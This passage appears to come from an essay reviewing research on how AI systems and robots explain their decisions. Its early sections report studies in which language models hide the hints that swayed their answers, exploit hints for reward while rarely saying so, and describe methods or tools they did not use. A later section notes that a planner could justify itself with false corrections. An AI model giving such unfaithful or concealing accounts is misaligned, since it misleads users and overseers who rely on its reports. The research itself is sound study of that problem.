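| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
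| Black square | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument for one answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |

When a user replied only, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", every model acknowledged the influence of this reply in close to 0% of cases. A model that changes its answer because a doctor doubts it may therefore present the new answer as the result of further thought.

Rates like these depend heavily on the test. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study that used six kinds of hint and found admission rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions, and found overall rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. But when he classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the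 methods agreed hardly more often than chance. Small differences in such scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

Readers may also never see the admissions. Young counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap. A keyword count can mistake a passing mention for an admission, and a short answer has less room to mention anything, but the gap still suggests that someone who reads only the answer would often not learn about the hint.

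Training may be partly responsible. Developers have usually trained ordinary models with reward programs that score the whole response, including the reasoning. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as such a program, it gave higher scores to responses that hid the cue than to ones that admitted it. Admitting to following a professor against one's own judgement looks worse than giving a confident argument. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, learned mainly from rewards for correct answers, regardless of how the reasoning looked. But such rewards don't guarantee openness either. According to Young, the Anthropic study found that when training on outcomes taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

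*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out a hint, and that checking for certain words can mislead. Suppose the professor's opinion prompts a model to recheck its arithmetic, and the model finds a mistake. The corrected arithmetic may be an accurate account of how it reached its answer, even though it omits what prompted the check. This doesn't excuse the model that made up a fact about the Hohokam, but it does show that testers should separate incomplete accounts from false ones, because a listener can ask for more detail about an incomplete account but may have no reason to question a false one.

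In 2026, some developers said that their models' stated reasoning was becoming weaker evidence of how the models reached their decisions.

### A sum and its explanation

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with the computation inside it. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

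The model had presumably learned to describe the school method from explanations that people wrote, and learned to add by being trained to predict the right text. Nothing in this training forced its description to match the way it added. Its explanation resembles those of Nisbett and Wilson's students, who also drew on common knowledge of how such things usually happen.

The school method proves that 95 is right, so the explanation would help a pupil check the sum. But it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know which sums the model was likely to get wrong, because it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

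The same research found that models' accounts are sometimes faithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, it used the square root of 64, as it said it had. But on a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. When a user suggested an answer to that problem, it worked backwards to find steps that led to the suggested answer.

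### Training models to report on themselves

If ordinary training doesn't make models' accounts match their computations, developers could train models directly to give accurate accounts. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and recorded how a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered with and without them. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what.

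Before training, Qwen got both parts right 8.9% of the time, mainly because it rarely predicted any change. After training, it got both right 83.4% of the time on new questions. Llama-3.1-8B reached only 58.1% after the same training on Qwen's behaviour. This suggests Qwen's advantage came partly from its own workings and not just from learning which questions are hard, though one comparison can't rule out that Qwen was simply better at the task. In another experiment, models similar to the one they were explaining did better than a larger but less similar model.

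Another way to check a model's account of its decisions is to give it preferences that nobody could guess. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose one flat, loan or holiday over another according to random weights on features such as a flat's natural light and quiet. The models could then describe these weights with some accuracy. Because the weights were random, common ideas about what buyers want wouldn't have been enough. Further training made the descriptions more accurate, including for decisions the experiment hadn't trained the models to make.

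There is a difficulty with training a model to explain itself, which is that the training can change the behaviour it is learning to explain. Suppose a model answers A with a hint and B without it, and its training examples say so. If the trained model now answers B either way, repeating what it learned would describe its former self. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tried to limit such changes by training the model to minimise

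error in explanations + λ × change in behaviour

where λ is how heavily the training penalises any departure from the model's original answers. Some behaviour changed anyway. In those cases, the trained model's explanations fitted its new behaviour more often than its old, even though all its training examples described the old. They did so 79% of the time for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgements that might depend on whether a story was in the first person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. With λ at zero, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

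The researchers then copied internal values from one question to another in the models trained on multiple-choice hints and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. In the model trained with the penalty, changes that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty had come to use some of the same computation to produce and explain its answer. Guo and colleagues don't claim that the model is aware of its thinking or can report everything in it.

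These results show that a model's account of itself can improve without anyone programming its reasons in. But in the experiments with hints, the researchers chose the factor and asked what would happen without it. The doctor asks "why?" because she doesn't know which factor to ask about. A model could answer every question about a marked hint correctly and still fail to mention an unmarked one. Li and colleagues also warn that in high-stakes uses, people should always check self-descriptions against more rigorous evidence.

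### When no goal is stored

Human-style explanation is harder to defend for a machine in which nobody can find a stored goal. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to them, can often be enough to judge whether such a machine's decision was justified. The explanation has to track the machine's behaviour so that people can predict what it will do, but it doesn't have to match the machine's internal workings.

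Zerilli compares machines with the people they replace. Suppose a council bans tall buildings because it wants to protect nearby parks and believes the buildings would spoil them. A resident can assess this reason without scanning the councillors' brains, and a scan would probably be less useful than the stated reason. If we accept such explanations from officials, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from a program that does the same job.

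He accepts that the machine's goal may be dull, such as scoring prisoners on their risk of reoffending. Its beliefs are whatever patterns it has learned, for example that young people with many arrests are high-risk. These beliefs needn't exist as separate items inside the machine. But if it treated a prisoner's Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, anyone who knew this would have enough reason to challenge its decision.

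Several explanations can predict the same decisions. In Rudin's example, a rule that mentioned race could reproduce fairly well the outputs of a program that never used it, and so wrongly suggest that the program did. To expose the mistake, someone would have to change only a prisoner's race in the data and see whether the score changed. Predicting a program's behaviour is therefore a good standard for an explanation only if the test includes situations that testers have deliberately altered.

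Zerilli also asks only that machine explanations be no less accurate than those people give for their own decisions. That is a low standard, given the experiments with stockings and photographs. He adds that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can assume good faith. This assumption was reasonable for programs that score prisoners, but it is a poor one for language models. Training rewarded the accounts that looked best, so a model's accounts can mislead even if it has no motive to deceive.

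*People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* points out that a goal keeps producing its result when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home, for example, will take another road if the usual one is closed. This makes goal explanations easier to test. If a robot's explanation cites a goal, testers can block its usual route and see whether it finds another way to the same result.

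A delivery robot that has learned its routes by trial and error, and stores no statement of what it wants, might claim that it took the ramp to save time. Testers could check this by running it 100 times in simulation with the lift open and clearly faster. If it takes the lift in 95 runs, and switches back to the ramp when they make the lift slow, the claim is a fair description of the robot, even though the words "save time" appear nowhere in its program. If it takes the ramp in 95 runs, the claim is probably false. The testers might then discover that the robot follows a yellow line on the floor wherever they move it. The faithful account would be that the line led it up the ramp. That is a cause, and describing it as a reason would credit the robot with a concern for time that it doesn't have.

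The same method would work for a language-model agent that has deleted a user's file and explains that the file was a duplicate. Its command log can confirm the deletion but not the reason. Someone could recreate the situation on a test machine and run the agent many times, both with the original file and with a version changed so that it is no longer a duplicate. Repeated runs are needed because such agents don't always act the same way. If the agent deleted the file in 18 of 20 runs when it was a duplicate and in 17 of 20 when it wasn't, duplication had little effect on the decision. Until someone has done such a test, the agent should present the deletion as a recorded fact and the reason as a guess.

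## Fitting the account to the listener's knowledge and purpose

When the doctor asks why the medicine is late, the hospital robot could send her its whole log of the delivery. The log may run to thousands of entries, all of them accurate, but she would have to search it for the answer. Sending everything still has an advantage, because a speaker who chooses what to tell people can also choose what to hide from them. Could one complete account therefore serve everyone?

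### Why one account can't serve everyone

The philosopher David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Nobody could give all of it, since the history of even the late delivery includes the wear on the lift's motor, the hospital's budget for repairs and the invention of the lift. Miller adds that showing someone a chain of causes does not yet explain the event, since most people couldn't interpret the chain.

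People narrow down an event's causal history by asking for a contrastive explanation, one that answers "why this rather than that?" The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Listeners often leave the foil unstated. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, and the foil might be leaving it closed, opening the window or letting Michael open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action equally well.

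*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes Lewis's view that someone who asks why one thing happened rather than another is asking how the actual causal history differs from that of the alternative. The answer can leave out whatever the two histories share. If someone asks why a robot took the ramp rather than the lift, the answer need not mention that it was carrying medicine to the ward. That is one cause of its trip up the ramp, but it would have been carrying the medicine in the lift too.

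Whether an answer explains a decision depends on which alternative the listener has in mind. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why it labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, "it has six legs" is enough, since spiders have eight. That answer would not explain why the program chose "beetle" rather than "fly", because flies also have six legs.

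Not everyone agrees that all why-questions have a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some people who ask about a plain fact are just curious and want an unbroken chain of causes. The contrastive questions they describe may compare what happened with an alternative, one object with another, or one time with another. The doctor, a lift technician and a safety investigator could all ask the robot, "Why was the delivery late?" and have different comparisons in mind:

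| Listener | Contrast | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The medicine came late rather than on time. | "I waited five minutes for a lift that didn't come, then took the ramp." |
| Technician | The robot's call failed, but a porter's call worked an hour later. | "I pressed the button at 14:03, but its light never came on." |
| Investigator | The robot waited today, but last week it went straight to the ramp. | "Today a nurse told me that the lift worked, and my settings rank a recent report above the log." |

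The explanation should also depend on why each person wants it. The doctor has to decide whether to send the next dose with a porter, so the robot might add that it will use the ramp until an engineer reports a repair. The technician has to fix the lift and doesn't need to hear about the nurse. The investigator wants to prevent another delay and may ask who chose the settings.

Because the three answers come from the same record, a hospital can keep that record complete, give people different accounts drawn from it, and let the investigator check those accounts against it. This addresses most of the worry that different accounts could hide information, as long as somebody checks them.

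### When the program has to guess the contrast

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends the earlier method for reading an agent's reasons off its goal tree. The new version uses the foil, the alternative named in the question, to filter those reasons. In the coffee example, the agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. If someone asks why, the original method returns six reasons, including that Ann was not in her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to the shop's. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, only two reasons remain, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own.

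The filter also drops the conditions for earlier actions. Winikoff reasons that a person who asks about one action implies it was the first to surprise them. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated goal trees, contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same length once the full explanation had more than ten reasons.

Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, with three situations for each. When they compared the two kinds of explanation, they preferred the shorter, contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems somewhat more than people given full ones, with medians on a five-point scale of 3.5 and 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 and 3.17 for the drone. But neither group differed significantly in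 trust from a third group given no explanation.

People preferred the full explanation in two situations, perhaps because the contrastive one didn't answer the question they had in mind. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and its contrastive explanation was that it had a spatula. The program had assumed that the foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had that foil in mind. The explanation also left out that the first side was ready. In the other situation, the drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. Its contrastive explanation was that it couldn't charge yet because it wasn't at the station. Anyone wondering why it had put off guiding the rescuer needed to know that its battery was low, which only the full explanation mentioned.

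Winikoff recommends letting the user state the foil, so the program doesn't have to guess it. If the user doesn't state one, the program can work out every possible foil and include any reason relevant to at least one of them. This makes the answer longer but less likely to leave out the reason the user wanted.

### What the listener already knows

A robot that knows the foil still has to decide how much to say. *XAI-P-T* (2020) applies the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of conversation to explanation: say what you believe, say as much as necessary, keep to what is relevant and say it well. The psychologist Denis Hilton also treated explanation as a kind of conversation, in which a good answer fills a gap in the listener's knowledge.

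How much a speaker needs to explain depends on common ground, a term that the psychologist Herbert Clark made central to the study of conversation. It means what the speakers know and know each other to know. Suppose the hospital has sent everyone a notice that the lift is out of order, and both the doctor and the robot have read it. The notice isn't yet common ground if the doctor doesn't know that the robot has read it. If the robot says only that it waited for the lift, she may conclude that it never received the notice. The robot should say that it read the notice but a nurse then told it the lift was running again.

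The doctor may also be mistaken about something, so that a decision that is reasonable given the robot's information makes no sense to her. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues worked out how a system could find and correct the mistakes that cause this confusion.

### Correcting the listener's picture

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call a system's explanation of a plan a "soliloquy" if it uses only the system's own model of the situation. In model reconciliation, the system instead corrects the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it. Each model contains the initial facts, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action.

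Let R be the robot's model and H the doctor's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when it is the best plan in the first model but not in the second:

C(π, R) = C\*(R), but C(π, H) > C\*(H)

An explanation is a set of corrections E, each of which changes one item in the doctor's model to match the robot's. The explanation is complete if the plan is then the best one in her corrected model:

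C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

Suppose that on another day the robot takes medicine up the ramp, which needs six minutes, and the doctor asks why. Their models differ in four places:

| Item | Robot's model | Doctor's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main lift, 2 minutes | Out of order | Working |
| Goods lift, 4 minutes | Open again after repairs | Closed for repairs |
| Medicine in the goods lift | Against the rules | Within the rules |
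| Garden door, not on any route | Locked | Unlocked |

In the robot's model, the ramp is the best route because it is the only way up. The doctor thinks the main lift is working and would be four minutes faster. She already believes the goods lift is closed, so if the robot tells her that the main lift is out of order, she will agree that the ramp was best. That single correction is a minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that is enough for her to agree.

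Then a porter mentions that the goods lift is open. The doctor still believes that it may carry medicine, so the ramp now looks two minutes too slow, and she may decide that the robot blundered. The robot could have prevented this by saying, "The main lift is out of order, and the rules forbid medicine in the goods lift." After that, she could learn that the goods lift is open, that the garden door is locked, or both, and the ramp would remain the best choice. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic. The plan has to stay the best one for every larger set of corrections E′ that contains E:

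C(π, H + E′) = C\*(H + E′)

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a monotonic explanation as one after which "no additional information about the robot model" can make the plan suboptimal or invalid. The shortest such explanation here has two corrections and leaves out half of the differences between the robot's model and the listener's.

The minimal explanation is not always part of the robust one. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, but the person watching doesn't know any of this and wonders why the robot tucks its arm. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will seem to lack a step. A robust explanation is that moving requires a lowered torso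 and that tucking the arm lowers it. This doesn't mention that moving requires a tucked arm, so a robot that gave the minimal explanation and then the robust one would say more than it had to.

A program finds these explanations by trying sets of corrections and checking whether the plan is the best one after each. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible sets, and each check may require planning the task again. In one block-stacking puzzle, finding a minimal explanation took 18 seconds when the models differed in three places and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. How much these explanations leave out also varies. In simulated problems with planetary rovers, correcting one or two of the ten differences was enough, while problems about transporting goods required correcting four or five of the five.

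A system can choose a plan that the listener already expects instead of explaining a different one. If the doctor expected the robot to hand the medicine to a porter, the robot could wait for a porter. The expected plan may be much less efficient, though, or even impossible, as when the doctor expects the robot to use a broken lift.

### The search-and-rescue study

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these explanations on people in a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A robot searched a damaged building while a human commander outside worked from an old map, so the commander could think that a route blocked by rubble was clear, or that a clear route was blocked.

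In the first part, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. The researchers asked 12 of the participants to make sure the teammate would see that each plan was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers asked the other 10 to do the same with as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So the participants could find the short explanation but tended not to look for it unless asked to be brief. Marking every difference was easy because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

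Some participants went beyond the theory by comparing the costs of particular routes or explaining why the plan was better than one obvious alternative. Others left out corrections that the teammate could work out afterwards. For example, if the robot has already driven down a corridor that the map shows as blocked, the teammate can infer that the rubble has gone. Similarly, a robot that has arrived by the ramp doesn't need to tell the doctor that the ramp was clear.

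In the second part, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available or merely workable. They won 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 to see an explanation. People who chose to see an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". However, whenever the explanation was complete, the correct answer was that the plan was the best, so a player who assumed that the robot was right would also have done well. Some players saw corrections that showed only that the plan would work, and they mostly judged those plans correctly too, which suggests that they were not just assuming the robot was right.

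Players asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best one on their own map. The theory that they need no explanation in this case assumes that a listener can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. The doctor, for example, may know all the relevant facts about the lifts but not have worked out from them which plan is best.

The study also measured how much doing what people expect raised the cost of the robot's plans. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, whereas plans that were already the best on the commander's map had a cost of 16. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. The researchers did not test monotonic explanations, and they knew exactly what each player believed because they had supplied the maps.

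### How many reasons people give

Related research on argument asks how many objections an explanation has to answer. Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026), in *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, gave 301 people short scenarios, each with a claim to explain, objections to it and possible replies. In one, Jessie saw Stephen at the crime scene, so Stephen is guilty. One objection is that his father says he was at dinner, and the other is that Stephen says he has never been there. Participants could choose from these replies:

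- The father is forgetful.
- A photograph shows Stephen at the scene two years ago.
- Neither Stephen nor his father is a reliable witness.
- Somebody used Jessie's credit card nearby, which is irrelevant to both objections.

An explanation is sufficient if it answers every objection and includes nothing irrelevant. It is compact if it is sufficient and no reply can be dropped. The replies about the forgetful father and the photograph together form a compact explanation, and so does the reply about unreliable witnesses on its own. This single reply is also minimal, because no sufficient explanation has fewer replies. Larger scenarios added a third objection that needed its own reply, so no single reply was sufficient.

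The table compares the replies participants chose with what they would have chosen at random, given how many they tended to pick. Every minimal explanation is also compact, and every compact one is sufficient.

| Type of explanation | Two objections: chosen | By chance | Three objections: chosen | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 51% | 32% | 18% | 8% |
| Compact | 33% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
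| Minimal | 23% | 16% | 4% | 3% |

People chose all three types more often than chance would predict. When the researchers instead treated every possible combination of replies as equally likely, this was no longer true of sufficient explanations in the larger scenarios. But with three objections, 82% of the explanations fitted none of the types, mostly because they were too short. People used an average of 1.48 replies for two objections and 1.74 for three, and more than half of the explanations in the larger scenarios consisted of one reply.

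This is weak evidence about what listeners want, since participants chose what to say, had little at stake and didn't have to convince anyone. Still, giving one good reply and waiting for the next objection is sensible when the listener can answer back. It works poorly for an incident report, which has to answer objections before anyone raises them. The robot could give the doctor in the corridor a single reason, but its report to the investigator should be sufficient without further replies.

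### Informing, justifying and excusing

Speakers also select facts to suit their own aims. Miller notes that people explain things to persuade and assign blame as well as to inform, and that the speaker and the listener may want different things from an explanation. He distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification shows that the decision was good, whether or not it describes how the speaker made it.

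The robot could say any of these about the late delivery, and all of them would be true:

- To inform: "A nurse told me that the lift was working, although the log listed it as out of order. I waited five minutes for it."
- To justify: "The nurse's report was newer than the log, and a working lift would have been four minutes faster than the ramp."
- To excuse: "A nurse told me that the lift was working."

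A justification is not dishonest if the listener asked for one. A hospital manager deciding whether to keep the robot's settings needs to know whether preferring recent reports is sensible. The excuse is more troubling because it names a factor that did affect the decision but omits the facts that count against the robot, which are the log and the five-minute wait. As a result, the doctor might reproach the nurse.

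Miller suggests that giving people a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better, if it gets them to act in some positive way. That would be hard to defend in a hospital, where a doctor who believes the wrong reason for a delay will try to fix the wrong thing.

Model reconciliation requires every correction to agree with the system's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a system could otherwise make its plans look good with corrections it knows to be false. For example, the robot could tell the doctor that both lifts are out of order. She would accept the ramp, and the lie would be at least as short as the truth about the rules. The researchers do defend leaving out true information, observing that doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors.

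The idea behind monotonic explanations suggests that a selection is fair, rather than an excuse, if the listener would still reach the same conclusion after hearing the rest. The robot's excuse fails this test because the doctor would change her mind about who was at fault if she learned that the log contained a warning for the robot. A program can calculate whether the ramp remains the best route, but it has no comparable way to calculate blame. A designer could approximate the test by having the robot mention the strongest recorded evidence against its decision whenever someone asks who or what was at fault.

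### Finding out what the listener knows

Model reconciliation requires a model of the listener. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the system already had one, but they acknowledge that in practice the system would have to learn it. The hospital robot could infer what people know from their jobs and from its record of what it has told them, and it may have seen the doctor read the notice by the lift. Miller adds that a person who states a foil indicates which part of the system's reasoning they don't understand. If the doctor asks, "Why didn't you use the goods lift?" she probably believes that the robot could have used it.

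The robot can also learn from the conversation that follows its first answer. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, labelled the parts of 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court hearings, Reddit question sessions and chatbot conversations. From these they derived a protocol that sets out which moves may follow which. After a question, the explainer either explains or asks for clarification. The listener can then acknowledge the explanation, ask a follow-up question or dispute what the explainer said. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the explainer can concede, counter or explain further before the two return to the original topic.

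The researchers tried the protocol with 14 people playing a computer board game about building railways. An assistant predicted where the opponent would build next, and a hidden person put its predictions into words. In one exchange, the assistant said the opponent was extending a route towards Kansas City. The player asked about Pittsburgh, heard the assistant's answer, and objected that the opponent was going to El Paso. The assistant agreed and changed its prediction, but it would have missed this correction if it could only explain.

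Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, players departed from it, for example by starting an argument before hearing the answer to their last question. But the hidden person was following the protocol's rules, which made a good fit more likely. The researchers also did not measure whether players understood the explanations.

Madumal and colleagues count an explanation as understood when the listener acknowledges it. The philosopher Douglas Walton proposed a stricter model with an examination, in which the explainer tests the listener's understanding. A busy doctor may say "I see" just to end the conversation, and she won't want to be tested on lifts. The robot could instead ask a question that is useful in itself, such as whether she wants the next dose sent by the ramp or with a porter. If she says to use the goods lift, the robot learns that she doesn't know the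 rule.

People may also volunteer less background to a machine. *Towards a Grounded Dialog Model for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the research, found that people often gave some background when they questioned another person, but almost never when they questioned a chatbot. The researchers suspected that people didn't expect the chatbot to understand it. The chatbots were Eliza, from the 1960s, and entrants in a 2016 competition, so people may well tell today's assistants more.

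If the robot underestimates what the doctor knows, it will usually just bore her, but a minimal explanation can fail. In the example with two lifts, the robot assumed that she thought the goods lift was closed. If she already knew that it had reopened, "the main lift is out of order" would not have satisfied her, even at first. The monotonic explanation would have worked either way, because it holds up whichever of the other facts she knows.

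It offers no such protection if the robot overestimates what she knows. If the robot wrongly assumes she knows that all the porters are busy, she could accept everything it said about the lifts and still wonder why it didn't give the medicine to a porter. She can ask, and the robot can answer without having had a good model of her beforehand. This favours the view that a system can manage by keeping a clear record and answering questions.

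But people ask only about what puzzles them. A doctor who knows only that the main lift is out of order has no reason to ask about the rule on medicine, because she doesn't know there is one. The next time she is in a hurry, she may hand the medicine to a porter and send him to the goods lift. To prevent that, the robot would have to recognise a mistaken belief that her question didn't reveal, and correct it before she acted on it.

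## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems

De Graaf and Malle advised designers to make machines explain themselves as people do, expecting this to help people trust a machine as much as it deserves. A test of that prediction must include some machines that are wrong, because if a machine is always right, any explanation that makes people trust it more will look like a success.

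### Appropriate reliance

A person relies on a system appropriately if they follow its advice when the advice is right and reject it when it is wrong. Suppose the hospital robot advises a doctor 100 times on whether to send medicine by the lift or the ramp, and 70 of its recommendations are right. When she rejects its advice, she uses the other route. The table shows how she might do with no explanations and with two kinds of explanation.

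| | Right advice she follows (of 70) | Wrong advice she follows (of 30) | Good decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50 | 10 | 70 |
| Explanations that only persuade | 67 | 29 | 68 |
| Explanations that help her spot mistakes | 63 | 5 | 88 |

With the persuasive explanations, she follows the robot 96 times instead of 60, and a questionnaire would probably record a large rise in trust, but her decisions are slightly worse than without explanations. With the helpful explanations, she follows it only 68 times and makes 18 more good decisions. Trusting the robot too little also leads to bad decisions, since without explanations she rejects 20 pieces of good advice.

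Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace worries about too much and too little trust back to the 1980s. Early studies of computer-based advice found that users followed it even when it was clearly wrong, while some accidents happened partly because operators trusted their control systems too little. Researchers still have no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and they often confuse it with appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers can ask about, whereas reliance is something people do, and the two don't always match. In a 1994 experiment described in the review, information about an expert system gave people a better sense of how reliable it was but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice.

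### A robot that would not steal

People who say that explanations build trust often have in mind evidence like the experiment in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019). The paper describes an imaginary robot shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one. It has a rule to leave the shop with everything the person wants, but a more important rule never to leave with anything it hasn't paid for, so it buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

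If someone asks why the robot didn't leave with both the glasses and the watch, the program works out a plan in which it does and checks which rules that plan would have broken. The robot answers that it could have left with both but would have broken a more important rule. If the person keeps asking, it explains that it would have had to take the glasses without buying them, which is worse than leaving the watch behind.

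The researchers showed transcripts of such conversations to 89 people and compared the robot's answers with two poorer versions. One curtly said only that the alternative would have broken more important rules. The other gave the same information as the full version, but in clumsy sentences that stayed close to the program's logical formulas. People rated on a five-point scale how well they understood what the robot was trying to say, how well they understood how it made decisions, and how much they trusted its ability "to obey norms in a principled way".

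Both ratings of understanding were higher for the full version than for either of the others. People also trusted the robot significantly more with the full version than with the clumsy one, but the difference between the full and curt versions was just short of significance (p = .060). So the clearest rise in trust came from putting the same information into better English. People may have trusted the robot more because they understood it better, or just because it spoke well.

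The experiment couldn't show whether people would have trusted a bad robot less, because the robot in the transcripts always followed its rules as well as it could. The participants also didn't have to rely on it. Winikoff's later studies of a pancake robot and a rescue drone found no significant difference in trust between people who got an explanation and people who got none.

Ratings of trust can also be a poor guide to what people do. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had people talk to a language model that gave either sensible advice or nonsense, such as holding daily interpretive dance sessions to improve harmony at work. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the sensible model's advice at 38 and the nonsensical model's at −33. Both models then gave the same reasonable-sounding advice about an everyday moral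 dilemma, and people changed their answers about equally whichever model they had talked to. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because following a good argument from a bad source can be rational. But a researcher who had only asked people how much they trusted each model would have wrongly predicted that the sensible one would influence them more.

### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those cases.

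In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional language model. Theta was right half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations gave evidence for the answer but did not claim to describe how the model had reached it.

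The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. Because half of Theta's answers were right, the last column gives people's average accuracy across right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
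| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any support, people agreed with Theta's wrong answers more often than with its right ones. This was because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's mistakes tended to be ones people would make anyway.

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. The increase was larger when Theta was right, and people's accuracy rose slightly overall. But explanations also discouraged people from asking follow-up questions, which might have exposed Theta's mistakes in an ordinary conversation. When Theta was wrong, an explanation lowered the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, and raised people's confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

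Sources did better, since people who saw them agreed more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they had clicked one of its sources and 24% if they had not. More careful people may have been more likely to click, which would explain some of that difference. The experiment's sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, which may not be true of the sources a chatbot gives.

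People also noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave were 213 million and 430 million, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. The researchers found these contradictions in the model's text and did not plant them, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, designers should be wary of training a system to give smoother explanations, because the training could remove contradictions without correcting the answers, and people would lose one of the few warnings they notice.

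### How much the explanation adds

Researchers can easily mistake the effect of advice for the effect of the explanation that comes with it. Suppose doctors classify 70% of scans correctly on their own, 80% when they see a program's answer, and 80% when they see the answer with an explanation. The explanation adds nothing, but a study that compares only the first and last groups would appear to show that it raises accuracy by ten percentage points.

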